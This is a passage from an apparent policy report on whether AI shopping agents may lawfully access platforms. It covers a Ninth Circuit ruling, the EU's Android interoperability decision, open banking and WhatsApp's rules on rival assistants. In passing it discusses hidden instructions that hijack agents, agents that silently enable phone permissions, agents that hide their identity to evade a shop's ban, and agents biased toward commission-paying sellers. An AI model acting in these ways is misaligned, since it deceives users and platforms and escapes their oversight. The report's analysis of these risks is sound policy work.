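Copyright law offers some precedent for that. In comments on the ruling published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls *Cablevision*, a case about a company that recorded television programmes for customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. But the Supreme Court's *Aereo* decision points the other way. The legal blog internetcases takes from it the principle that an operator can be responsible if it built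 its system to produce the disputed result, even when a user pressed the button first. That principle could apply to Meta, which built Muse to shop on other companies' websites.

If a court found that Meta accesses Amazon, Meta would have to show that it was authorised. This would be difficult under *Power Ventures*, because Amazon has asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse. Meta could argue from *Van Buren* that the gate is open, since the customer's password still works and Amazon objects only to her choice of software. A Ninth Circuit ruling under California's law, *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), supports this argument. Rimini had used automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited to download files for Oracle's customers. The court held that using a forbidden method did not violate that law when the customers were entitled to the files. But *Van Buren* left open what kinds of restriction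 count as gates, so Meta could not be confident of winning.

These rules could push agent makers towards a less secure design. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. They could do this by running the agent in the user's browser, but hidden instructions are a danger there when her other accounts are open. Makers ought to choose between a browser and a remote machine based on security, but the ruling gives them a legal reason to prefer the browser.

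### A legal test based on loyalty

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes that authorization depend on whom an agent is acting for rather than where it runs. A company whose agent follows a user's directions would be presumed to have that user's permission to access a website. The company would lose this protection if the website's operator could show that the company had used the session for its own purposes.

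Wu takes this from the law of agency, in which someone acting for another has authority only for the task at hand and must act loyally. A user who asks an agent to buy a kettle lets the agent's maker process the page for that purchase, but not use her login for its own commercial projects. On the trial court's findings, Perplexity would pass this test, since it had users' permission and transmitted their data to carry out their requests.

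No court has adopted the proposal, but it would treat Comet and Muse alike and give makers a legal incentive to be loyal. One difficulty is that the website never sees the user's instructions. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through the lawsuit. An agent can also serve two interests in one purchase. If it buys the kettle its user asked for but picks the offer that pays its maker a commission, it is still carrying out her request, though badly. Wu would leave many differences between agents to contract, disclosure and competition law, so his test would probably catch misuse of a login more easily than a biased recommendation.

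### What platforms can still do

Amazon can still block agents by technical means. The ruling does not require it to stop trying to detect the Assistant, and Wu cites a court declaration in which Amazon's engineers describe building a "digital fingerprint" to recognise Comet. An agent maker that evades such a block may not violate the CFAA if its agent works as Comet does. But Wilson Sonsini points out that the court left open claims under other federal laws, such as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumventing technical protections.

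Amazon can also enforce its terms against customers. According to a footnote in the opinion, the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon's conditions allow it to close the account of a customer who uses a forbidden agent. Wu finds no sign in the record that Amazon has done this to anyone using the Assistant. If it did, Amazon would lose a customer and some goodwill, but the customer could lose much more, such as her order history and any subscriptions tied to the account.

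Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* argues that the ruling moves liability towards users instead of removing it. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, a platform that wants to keep agents out can pursue her, and a threatening letter may be enough to make her give up. A company might do this even though it looks like bad business, since the recording industry spent years suing its own customers. The court said that Congress probably did not mean to expose these users to criminal liability under the CFAA, but that doesn't rule out a civil claim for breach of contract.

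The remaining option is to sue the agent's maker on other grounds. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels, which here would mean interfering with Amazon's servers, and tortious interference, which could mean inducing customers to break their agreements with Amazon. Goldman compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. An honest shopping agent does less harm, but the case suggests that a company can be liable even if it only supplies the tool. Amazon seems to be moving in this direction. Constantin describes Amazon's amended complaint and its block of Muse as relying more on contract law than on hacking law.

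Goldman sees good reasons on both sides. If courts enforce every website's terms strictly, people will have to check that they have permission before visiting a site, and may incur serious liability by accident. But Amazon made its wishes very clear, and website owners do need legal support against hostile traffic, though he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

### No right to be served

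A customer who uses an agent like Comet's is probably not helping anyone to hack Amazon, but the ruling does not require Amazon to sell to her through it. In the kettle example, the shop with the £20 offer could still turn her agent away, and she would still lose £3. The ruling protects the agent's maker from one kind of lawsuit if the agent gets in, but access still depends on the shop's defences and on whether the shop wants the agent's business.

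This also makes it harder to say what a loyal agent should do when a shop has banned it. An agent that identifies itself may be blocked, but one that hides what it is may find the cheaper kettle and put its user's account at risk. The agent's maker benefits when it works in more shops, while the user bears much of the risk. At the least, a loyal agent should tell her about the ban and let her decide, because she may care more about keeping her account than about saving £3.

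A right to be served would have to come from other laws. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes as a federal framework for consumer-facing agents. The EU already requires some platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors.

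## Mandates to open the operating system

EU law gives agent makers a right to use parts of another company's system, which the Ninth Circuit did not give them. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission has designated as controlling an important gateway between businesses and consumers. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google under the DMA to open 11 features of Android to rival AI assistants. Google had kept many of these features largely for Gemini.

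### Article 6(7) and the specification decision

The European Commission designated eight Google services in September 2023, including Android, Chrome and Google Play. Google has had to comply fully since 7 March 2024, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

Article 6(7) of the act requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' services effective access, free of charge, to the same operating-system features that its own services use. If Gemini can read the screen when the user holds down the home button, a rival must be able to do so too, but a rival could not demand this under the article if no Google service could do it. A gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of the operating system if it justifies them. Most of the dispute over AI assistants is about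 how far that exception goes.

Because the article is general, the act also lets the Commission specify what a particular company must do to comply. According to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), the Commission has three months to send the company its preliminary findings and six to adopt a final decision, and it invites comments from other companies and the public in between. It opened the Android case on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures on 27 April.

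The result, called a specification decision, binds Google, even though the Commission's press release was headed "guidance". It is not a finding that Google broke the law, and it carries no fine. The Commission can still bring a separate case for non-compliance, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026).

*Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal in its older Android case in July, after eight years. That antitrust case punished past conduct. The Commission took less than six months to finish this specification decision, which sets out future conduct.

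Scott Morton (2026), an economist at the think tank Bruegel, argues in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that speed is essential in opening the operating system. She points out that most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other way to reach them. Google spent tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. That denied rivals the queries they needed to improve, and a decade of antitrust cases largely failed to undo the damage. She sees Google's decision to reserve Android features for Gemini as the same strategy in a new market.

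The comparison with search is reasonable but not conclusive. As Scott Morton acknowledges, AI companies compete at least as strongly today as search engines did when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. Muse became popular without special access to the iPhone, but it browses on Meta's machines, so its success doesn't show that a rival can do well at tasks that depend on the phone's own apps and data.

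### What rivals will gain

The decision sorts the 11 features into four groups: starting the assistant, context, actions and computing resources. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, counts 12, out of 13 in the April draft. The difference seems to come from access to Google's own apps, which the draft listed separately and the Commission now treats as part of structured integration.

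The first group covers how a user starts the assistant. On Android, holding down the home button or the navigation handle opens Gemini or Google's Circle to Search, which also receives what is on the screen. Users will be able to assign that shortcut to a rival, which will receive the same information.

Wake words such as "Hey Google" are harder to copy because they depend on a dedicated chip that keeps listening when the display is off. Scott Morton explains that Google had closed this chip to other companies. Rivals will be able to register their own wake words with it, and eventually several assistants will be able to listen at once. A user could then call one assistant for shopping and another for messages, so the choice of default would matter less.

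The second group covers context, meaning what the assistant knows about the user's situation. Android apps can put data in AppSearch, a central store on the phone that an assistant can search quickly. Google gave access only to the default assistant, and only one app can hold that role at a time, so users had to replace Gemini as the default before a rival could have this data. Under the decision, an assistant no longer has to be the default to get access.

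Rivals will also be able to offer unprompted suggestions, as Google does with its Magic Cue feature. For example, if a user's partner messages her to ask about her flight, the assistant could find the flight number in her email and display it. The third context feature is live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers, which an assistant needs to recognise an object or guide someone through a form.

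The third group, actions, matters most for personal agents. Rivals will be able to call the functions that apps publish through AppFunctions, as Gemini already can. According to the European Commission, this includes functions in Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Rivals will also be able to automate actions on the screen through Computer Control, so an agent can, for instance, read a shopping list in one app and order the items in another. They will also be able to change system settings, such as Bluetooth or screen brightness.

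The last group covers computing resources. Google's small model Gemini Nano runs on the phone, which is faster and more private than sending data to a server. Rivals will be able to use the phone's built-in models with the same performance as Google's services, or install their own models on equal terms. They will also get the same right as Google's apps to keep working in the background. Without that right, Android might stop an agent halfway through an order when the user turns off the screen.

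Google must provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It must document the features, let developers test them, and make any new functions available as soon as its own services get them. It may not make rivals' users go through unnecessarily cumbersome settings. Scott Morton notes that platforms have defeated earlier remedies with burdensome permissions and warnings.

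Phone manufacturers may still decide which assistant comes preinstalled, and may sell that position. So a rival could match Gemini's abilities and still be an app users have to find and install. If paying for the default position works as well for assistants as it did for search, equal access may not change many people's habits.

The main deadline is the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for wake words at once. The April draft set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for many of the features, so the final decision gives Google about seven more months for those.

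### Certification for five features

Google may require certification before an assistant can use five of the 11 features. These five, which the decision calls restricted features, include all three ways of acting on the phone.

| Group | Available without certification | Google may require certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting the assistant | Home button or navigation handle; wake words | |
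| Context | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Central store of app data; context-aware intelligence, including unprompted suggestions |
| Actions | | Structured integration; screen automation; system settings |
| Computing resources | Built-in models; the rival's own models; running in the background | |

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. From that day it must accept applications and answer each one within four weeks, so a well-prepared company could be certified before the features open in August. The terms must be objective, apply equally to everyone, and concern only privacy, security and integrity, so Google cannot add commercial requirements.

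According to Wolters Kluwer, the conditions include "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let an assistant interpret what the user wants and act on it. The assistant must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include hidden instructions that hijack it. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have policies for testing the assistant's resilience.

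These conditions concern competence and security, not loyalty, so an assistant that favours shops that pay its maker could meet all of them. Leaving loyalty out is probably right for a rule about access, since it would be odd for Google to judge whether a competitor is loyal to its users. But it means users can't tell from a certificate whose interests the assistant serves.

Developers can apply for certification to Google or to an independent trusted certification authority. However, Google approves these authorities, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can seriously harm users.

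Developers may face another hurdle before certification. FSFE's *DMA* (2026), a submission from the Free Software Foundation Europe, objects to Google's plan to make every Android developer register before people can install their software. Developers would have to identify themselves, sign contracts and pay a fee. FSFE asked the Commission to keep the right to interoperate separate from this scheme. A large AI company could register easily, but a volunteer who publishes an open-source agent under a pseudonym might give up.

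### A gatekeeper that vets its own rivals

Google has a conflict of interest because it will help decide which competitors may match Gemini. Wolters Kluwer observes that the restricted features, which let an assistant see what is happening and act on it, are almost exactly the ones a rival would value most. Google could delay a rival for months without unfairly rejecting it, by interpreting "adequately hardened" strictly and leaving the rival to argue its case.

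The four-week limit and the outside certifiers make it harder for Google to obstruct assistants openly, but they help less if Google chooses certifiers who share its view of the risks, or suspends an assistant after it has attracted users. Wolters Kluwer notes that the decision sets no clear standard of proof for a suspension, and that Play Protect, Google's existing tool for disabling harmful apps, has produced false positives.

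The commentary also argues that the final decision is harder to enforce than the draft. The April draft would have required Google to create or open an API through which developers could register the sound of their wake words. The final text requires only that developers have "the ability" to register it. An outside developer can test a documented API against its documentation and report any difference to the Commission. If Google can provide the same ability in any way it likes, including through poorly documented channels, it is harder to tell when Google has failed to comply.

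The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz called these two kinds of oversight fire alarms and police patrols. With fire alarms, the regulator responds to problems reported by the people affected, while with police patrols it has to look for problems itself. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission has moved towards police patrols, which take more resources, partly because it also reduced what outsiders will see. The draft would have required Google to prepare public versions of five kinds of progress report. The final decision requires this automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for the other four kinds only if the Commission asks.

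These are good objections, but the commentary underrates an advantage of duties based on outcomes. An API can match its documentation and still be too slow to use, whereas the decision requires rivals' access to be as effective as Google's own. Rivals can test part of this by timing the same task with Gemini and with their own assistant on the same phone. That would catch a slow connection, but it would not help a company still waiting for a certificate.

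### The case that agents are different

Google's fullest reply came in August. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), both senior members of Android's security team, argue that assistants with deep access to a phone create new dangers. Ordinary apps run in sandboxes that keep them out of each other's data, and tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity this way every day. An agent that can work across apps could do much more damage if someone hijacked it through instructions hidden in a message or a web page. They add that technical standards for agents are still immature. For example, a European AI security standard published in December 2025 does not yet cover in detail how agents can go wrong.

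They object to parts of the decision that certification doesn't cover. Any app may request live data from the microphone, camera and screen, which they say is exactly what malware writers want. They also write that the Commission requires a way for users to bypass certification, so users could give any app screen automation. A scammer could then talk a victim through the steps. The Commission's published explanation of the safeguards doesn't mention such a bypass. If it exists, it would be the best route for small developers who can't get certified, but also the most dangerous for users who are easily pressured.

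Twelve security experts signed the post. Some are from independent companies, although several work for firms that test or certify products and might gain business from a strict scheme. Much of the post's evidence is about fraud in general, such as the number of people who receive scam calls. This evidence shows that criminals target phones, but not how much the risk would grow if a rival assistant had Gemini's access.

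The risk from hijacked agents is better supported. In the Chinese tests described earlier, agents preinstalled on phones from large manufacturers turned on powerful permissions without telling users. This counts against opening the features without any checks. It also counts against relying on phone makers to vet assistants, the alternative Google prefers in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*.

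The post's complaint about live sensor data is also partly fair. It is strange that an assistant may need a certificate to dim the screen but not to receive a continuous camera feed. But Kleidermacher and Liderman call this access "hidden", whereas the European Commission says that rivals' access is subject to the same user consent and awareness conditions as Google's. Kleidermacher and Liderman also write that apps could get certified by outside certifiers "without any oversight by Google", which is hard to reconcile with Google's power to approve those certifiers and revoke their certificates.

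Some certification therefore seems justified for screen automation and access to data across apps, but that doesn't mean Google should run it. A fairer scheme would define "adequately hardened" with published tests, such as how often an assistant obeys instructions hidden in a page, and would apply them to Gemini too. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes, so a rival that does as well as Gemini on these tests should pass, even if it is far from perfectly safe.

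*Google, Apple need to preserve AI assistant choice, senior EU official says* (Crofts, 2026) reports that a Commission director publicly rejected the security arguments in June and said that safeguards were in place. The same month, *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) treated them as a lobbying strategy. The Commission seems to have taken the arguments more seriously than the director's remarks suggest, since it added the certification scheme between the April draft and the final decision.

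### The earlier decision on Apple

The Commission had been much stricter with Apple. Its 2025 decision under Article 6(7) concerned how other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones, connect to iPhones. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission held that a gatekeeper cannot choose which companies benefit from interoperability. Apple could not refuse a company access merely because it distrusted the company, since nobody outside Apple could verify that judgement.

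It also read the exception for integrity narrowly. According to the Apple decision, EU legislators considered letting gatekeepers cite cybersecurity and data protection in general, but chose to let them cite only the integrity of the system. The conditions for Android assistants are hard to reconcile with that reading, because requiring a developer to have good policies for monitoring AI vulnerabilities largely means judging whether to trust that developer.

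The Apple decision was also more precise in places than the April draft for Android. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* notes that the decision set latency and bandwidth figures for one kind of direct Wi-Fi connection, so anyone with the right equipment could measure whether Apple complied. The Android draft gave such figures less consistently and relied on a comparison with Google's own services.

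The most likely explanation, which Wolters Kluwer also favours, is that the Commission considers agents riskier than accessories. The distinction is sensible because a hijacked agent can do much more harm than faulty headphones. But the Commission has accepted that a gatekeeper may screen its rivals in some circumstances, and Apple will probably ask for the same treatment.

Apple has good reason to care about the Android decision because Article 6(7) also applies to iPhones, and the Commission could issue a similar decision about Siri. Although Apple competes with Google in phones and might benefit from a burden on Android, its response to the consultation warned that the draft measures would create unjustifiable privacy and security risks, including accidental recording by assistants that listen for a wake word (Apple, 2026).

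Google and Apple have approached that risk differently. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) notes that Google launched Gemini on Android first and dealt with the regulators afterwards, while Apple sought an agreement first and then held back the new Siri from the EU. Apple's approach exposes a weakness in any duty of equal treatment. A company can satisfy the duty by giving a feature to nobody, which leaves its users with neither its own assistant nor a rival with the same abilities. Scott Morton expects Apple to give way soon because it will want to sell phones with the new Siri to Europeans. She also wants the Commission to look into the Gemini partnership that Apple and Google announced in January 2026. If Google's models power the assistants on both kinds of phone, opening Android alone may not preserve much competition.

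### Google's challenge in court

Google and its parent, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Android decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that Google cited privacy concerns and is also contesting an order to share search data with competitors.

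A challenge of this kind does not suspend a decision unless the court orders it, so Google still has to prepare for the 2027 deadlines. Google can cite the Apple decision to argue that the Commission has departed from its own reading of the law. But the departure was in Google's favour, and a court that insisted on consistency might decide that Google should have less control over certification.

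### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's smartphone law covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, but has no separate category for AI assistants. Under the law, Apple and Google may not stop other companies' apps from using operating-system functions as effectively as their own software does, unless a reason such as cybersecurity justifies it. Assistants that run as apps can benefit from this rule. Since December 2025, Apple has let iPhone owners in Japan use the side button, which normally starts Siri, to open another company's voice assistant. This makes the other assistant quicker to open, but doesn't let it act in other apps.

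In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms. This lets the CMA impose conduct requirements on them, including on interoperability. The designation alone doesn't open any features to rival assistants, which gain only the access the CMA later requires.

### What apps can still refuse

The Android decision binds Google but not the developers of other apps, and this is its most important limit. Structured integration covers only tasks "that the apps and the user have chosen to make available". Google has to open functions in its own apps, but a bank, an airline or a shop doesn't have to offer any. The central data store also holds only what apps decide to put there and share. Rivals have no complaint against Google if an app leaves out the functions they most need.

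Screen automation could get around the need for an app's consent. The European Commission describes structured integration as depending on that consent, but mentions only the user's consent for screen automation. This suggests that developers have no veto over screen automation under the decision, though the Commission doesn't address the question directly in its explanation. The answer may depend on how Google treats Gemini, since rivals are entitled only to equal access. Google currently limits which apps Gemini can automate, and if it applied the same limits to every assistant, rivals could automate only those few apps.

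Developers can also still block agents themselves, as many Chinese apps did with the Doubao phone even though its manufacturer cooperated fully. Article 6(7) does not prevent European apps from doing the same. Amazon is a gatekeeper under the DMA for its marketplace and advertising business, but the article applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants. From August 2027, a rival assistant should be able to open a shop's app on an Android phone as easily as Gemini can, but the shop could still block both assistants.

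## Mandates to open data, accounts and messaging

A few laws require services themselves to work with outside software, whereas opening Android to rival assistants doesn't oblige any shop or bank to deal with them. Since 2018, large British banks have had to admit outside software that acts for their customers. This system, known as open banking, now handles tens of millions of payments a month in the UK. Under EU law, WhatsApp has had to connect with rival messaging apps since 2024, but it has connected with only two small ones. Since June 2026, an order has also required it to carry rival AI assistants free of charge.

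### How a customer lets software into her bank account

In open banking, a customer authorises a company other than her bank, known as a third party, to read her account or start a payment from it. The process has four steps:

1. She chooses her bank in the third party's app and says what she wants, such as sharing her transactions or paying a shop £23.
2. The third party sends the request to the bank's API, with a digital certificate that proves which licensed company it is.
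3. Her phone opens the bank's own app, which shows who is asking and for what. She logs in and approves.
4. The bank issues a token, a string of characters that works only for what she approved. The third party presents it whenever it contacts the bank for her.

The third party never learns her password, and she can withdraw her approval at the bank without changing it.

Permission to read an account can last for months, but an ordinary payment needs fresh approval each time, which is safe but inconvenient for an agent that buys groceries every week. Variable recurring payments come closer to what an agent needs because, as IT Brief UK explains, they let a customer give ongoing consent for repeated payments. A customer might let a third party pay up to £50 at a time and £200 a month without asking again. The UK mandate covers only "sweeping", which moves money between a person's own accounts,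 so an agent can top up a customer's savings this way, but paying a shop depends on commercial arrangements. The first of these had not yet started when Payment Expert published *UK Open banking hits 16 million users with VRPs around the corner* in December 2025.

### Results in the UK and the EU

UK open banking began with a 2017 order from the Competition and Markets Authority, according to Open Banking Expo. The order required the nine largest banks and building societies to adopt a common API standard and pay for a body, now called Open Banking Limited, to run it.

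Open Banking Limited (2026) counted 40.2 million payments in June 2026, up from almost 33 million in November 2025. It also counted 2.81 billion API calls, about 70 for every payment, which suggests that third parties mostly use the system to read accounts.

The number of people using open banking is less certain. Open Banking Limited reported 18.8 million "user connections" in June, down 4.2% in a month but above the 16.5 million it reported in January. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* points out that one person with accounts at several brands counts several times, though Open Banking Limited sometimes calls connections "users".

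The banks' interfaces are fairly reliable. In June the average bank's API was available 99.35% of the time, which means almost five hours of downtime in the month. Weighted by use, availability was 99.80%, so busier interfaces tended to do better. In September 0.48% of calls failed, or about 14 million, according to Open Banking Limited. An agent needs to be able to tell a failed payment from a slow one, or it may pay twice.

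The EU gave its residents much the same rights through its second Payment Services Directive, which also took effect in January 2018. The directive didn't prescribe a single API standard, so several emerged, and third parties had to handle differences between countries and banks. The European Commission reviewed the directive in 2023 and found that poor interfaces and obstacles set up by banks still hindered third parties, but decided against a single standard because of the cost of replacing the existing ones. EU banks publish statistics on their own interfaces, but no EU body publishes a monthly total like the British one, so it is hard to say how far uptake lags behind the UK's.

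### The American dispute over fees

In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue a rule to implement it until October 2024. The rule barred banks from charging third parties for access, and banks sued immediately. In 2025, under new leadership, the bureau decided to rewrite the rule, and a federal court stopped it from enforcing the old one in the meantime. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, used the pause to negotiate fees with the companies that connect apps to bank accounts.

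The new version of the CFPB's open-banking rule was under review within the Trump administration in early August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). The bureau was moving to lift the ban on fees, according to *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026). This may not end the litigation. Experts said that either the banks or the financial technology companies would sue, depending on the details of the fees (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

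Many Americans connect apps to their bank accounts through private agreements that a bank can reprice or end. This system leaves out customers who don't bank online because it identifies people by their usernames and passwords. Shah (2026) argues in *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking* that the technology to include them already exists.

Running these interfaces costs banks money, and a modest fee could pay for better ones. But even a small charge per call adds up. British third parties made about 150 calls per connection in June. At a hypothetical price of one penny per call, each connection would cost £1.50 a month, which a free budgeting app couldn't easily afford. An agent that checks a balance before every purchase might make many more calls. A bank that also offers its own assistant would have a reason to set the fee high.

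### Messaging between WhatsApp and other apps

The Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to let other messaging apps connect to it free of charge. A user of a small app could write to her friends on WhatsApp without a WhatsApp account. Any app that connects must serve people in the EU, use end-to-end encryption and complete Meta's onboarding process.

The duty has applied since March 2024, but WhatsApp did not connect to other apps until 2025, when it added one-to-one chats with BirdyChat and Haiket. Group chats followed in December 2026. Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, reports that BirdyChat, now called Balsio, is the only app that supports them so far, though Meta expects its other partners to follow soon. WhatsApp users must turn on third-party chats before anyone on another app can reach them.

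The delay was partly technical, since two companies had to make encrypted messages work across both apps. Price was not a factor, because there was no charge. Larger rivals also had little wish to join. Signal and Threema, which compete on privacy, said they would not connect because they could not vouch for what happened to their users' data in the other app. Most Europeans who want to reach someone on WhatsApp already have it, and someone who installs Balsio instead still has to persuade her friends to change a setting.

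In principle, this route could let a messaging app with a built-in agent read WhatsApp messages sent to its user and draft or send replies. The app would reach only contacts who had opted in, and they might not expect software to read what they write.

### WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants

A second dispute concerns the WhatsApp Business API, which companies such as hotels and airlines use to answer customers in WhatsApp. AI companies also used it to let people add ChatGPT, Perplexity or the Spanish assistant Luzia as a contact and message it.

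On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of its WhatsApp interface. AI providers could no longer use it if an assistant was the main thing they offered, though a hotel could still use AI to answer its guests. Dataconomy (2025) reproduces the clause, which lets Meta decide "in its sole discretion" who is an AI provider and what counts as the main function. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, was unaffected because it is built into WhatsApp and doesn't use the interface.

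Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its position by giving Meta AI a prominent place in WhatsApp. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the case continued (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January, with daily fines of R$250,000 (PPC Land, 2026).

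The European Commission opened its own case in December and warned Meta in February that it might impose temporary measures. On 4 March Meta readmitted assistants in the EU for a fee. *WhatsApp AI policy in 2026* (Sarram, 2025), a guide by the head of a company that builds WhatsApp agents, puts the fee at roughly 6 to 15 US cents per message, depending on the country. Meta charged for each message an assistant sent, so splitting one answer into three short messages tripled the fee. At those rates, sending one user ten messages a day would have cost the assistant's maker between $18 and $45 a month.

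The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect in practice as the ban. In May Meta offered a month of free access, but on 9 June the Commission ordered it to restore free access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta had five working days to comply and risked a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said the Commission had last used its power to impose such measures in 2019. She also stressed that Meta only had to return to what it had been doing and did not have to build anything.

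*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's objection that some of the world's largest companies would now get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The objection has become stronger since 1 October, when, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), all businesses began paying again for messages that answer a customer. A German hotel now pays to answer a guest, while OpenAI can answer the same person for free. But a hotel doesn't compete with Meta AI, and the Commission is concerned about a fee that applies to Meta's rivals but not to Meta's own assistant. A charge based on the cost of delivering a message would address both complaints better than free access or the March fee.

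Meta also argued that technical pressures justified the ban and that AI companies did not need WhatsApp. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, because Muse and ChatGPT have large audiences in their own apps, but it is weaker for a start-up whose users know it only as a WhatsApp contact. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May.

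| Where the user's number is registered | Rival assistants on WhatsApp, as of 15 October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Italy and the rest of the European Economic Area | Allowed; no charge since 13 May |
| Türkiye | Allowed; no charge |
| Brazil | Allowed; Meta charges per message |
| Everywhere else, including the UK and the US | Banned |

Meta says it allows rivals' general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to. British users can reach Meta's own agent, Muse, through WhatsApp, but not those rival assistants.

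Even in the EU, the order only makes an assistant another contact in the user's list. The assistant can't read her other chats or write to her friends, and it can reply freely only within 24 hours of her last message. After that, it needs a message template that Meta has approved, even to tell her that her flight has changed. The order gives AI companies a way to reach customers, but the agent still has to do its work elsewhere.

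### Access to one's own data

Data portability is the right to take one's data from one service and use it with another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has included a version of this right since 2018, but a company normally has a month to respond, and the user gets a copy that soon goes out of date. Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring gatekeepers to give users, and any third party a user authorises, free "continuous and real-time access" to data the user has provided or generated.

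Under the article, an agent with a user's permission could read her Amazon orders as she places them, along with records showing that her kettle is three years old and that she returned the last one because it was too loud. This reduces the advantage that platforms get from years of customer records. But the article gives the agent no right to place, change or cancel an order. It also doesn't cover the prices of products she hasn't looked at yet, which she would most like to compare.

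Open banking law is unusual because it requires banks to support both reading an account and starting a payment, which it treats as separate services. Australia's Consumer Data Right originally covered only data sharing, but a 2024 amendment allows the government to extend it to actions, such as switching to another supplier. An agent needs a law that covers actions, and so far few exist outside payments.

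### Why some mandates worked better

UK open banking had a named technical standard, published performance figures, a ban on charging for basic access, rules on who pays for errors, and a regulator that licensed third parties. These arrived at roughly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. EU law had similar rules on price, licensing and refunds, but third parties there still struggled with inconsistent interfaces, which is some evidence that the UK's standard helped. But the UK also had a dedicated body to chase slow banks, so the standard alone may not explain the difference.

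In the WhatsApp case, Meta introduced a fee within weeks of the Commission's first warning, and the fee had almost the same effect as an earlier ban. If a law grants access without addressing price, the platform can easily use a fee to get around it.

Licensing determines who can refuse a third party access. A British bank can't reject a company because it dislikes the company's business, since the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has already decided that the company is fit to operate. By contrast, Meta runs its own onboarding for messaging apps, and Google will have a say in certifying Android assistants.

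Liability rules for unauthorised payments remove a good excuse for banks to refuse third parties access to accounts. The bank must normally refund the customer first, even if the payment went through a third party, and can then recover the money from the third party if it was at fault. These rules would help less when an agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing, because the customer probably did authorise the payment.

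The messaging duty shows that a price rule and a technical specification aren't enough if few companies want to use them. The chatbot order took effect much faster because the interface already existed and the assistants' makers were waiting to return.

### What shopping, travel and social media lack

| | UK banks | Online shops | Travel | Social media |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical standard | Compulsory for nine banks | Voluntary, such as UCP | Voluntary, such as the airlines' NDC | Voluntary, such as ActivityPub |
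| Price rule for acting | Basic payments free | None | None | None |
| Who admits outside software | The regulator, by licence | Each shop | Each airline or booking site | Each network |
| Performance figures | Published monthly | None required | None required | None required |
| Liability for errors | Refund rules for payments | Payment and consumer law, with no rule for agents | Payment and consumer law, with no rule for agents | No rule for agents |

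Amazon, Booking.com and the largest social networks are gatekeepers, so their EU users have the right to continuous access to their own data. But companies in these three sectors have no general duty to let software act on a customer's behalf.

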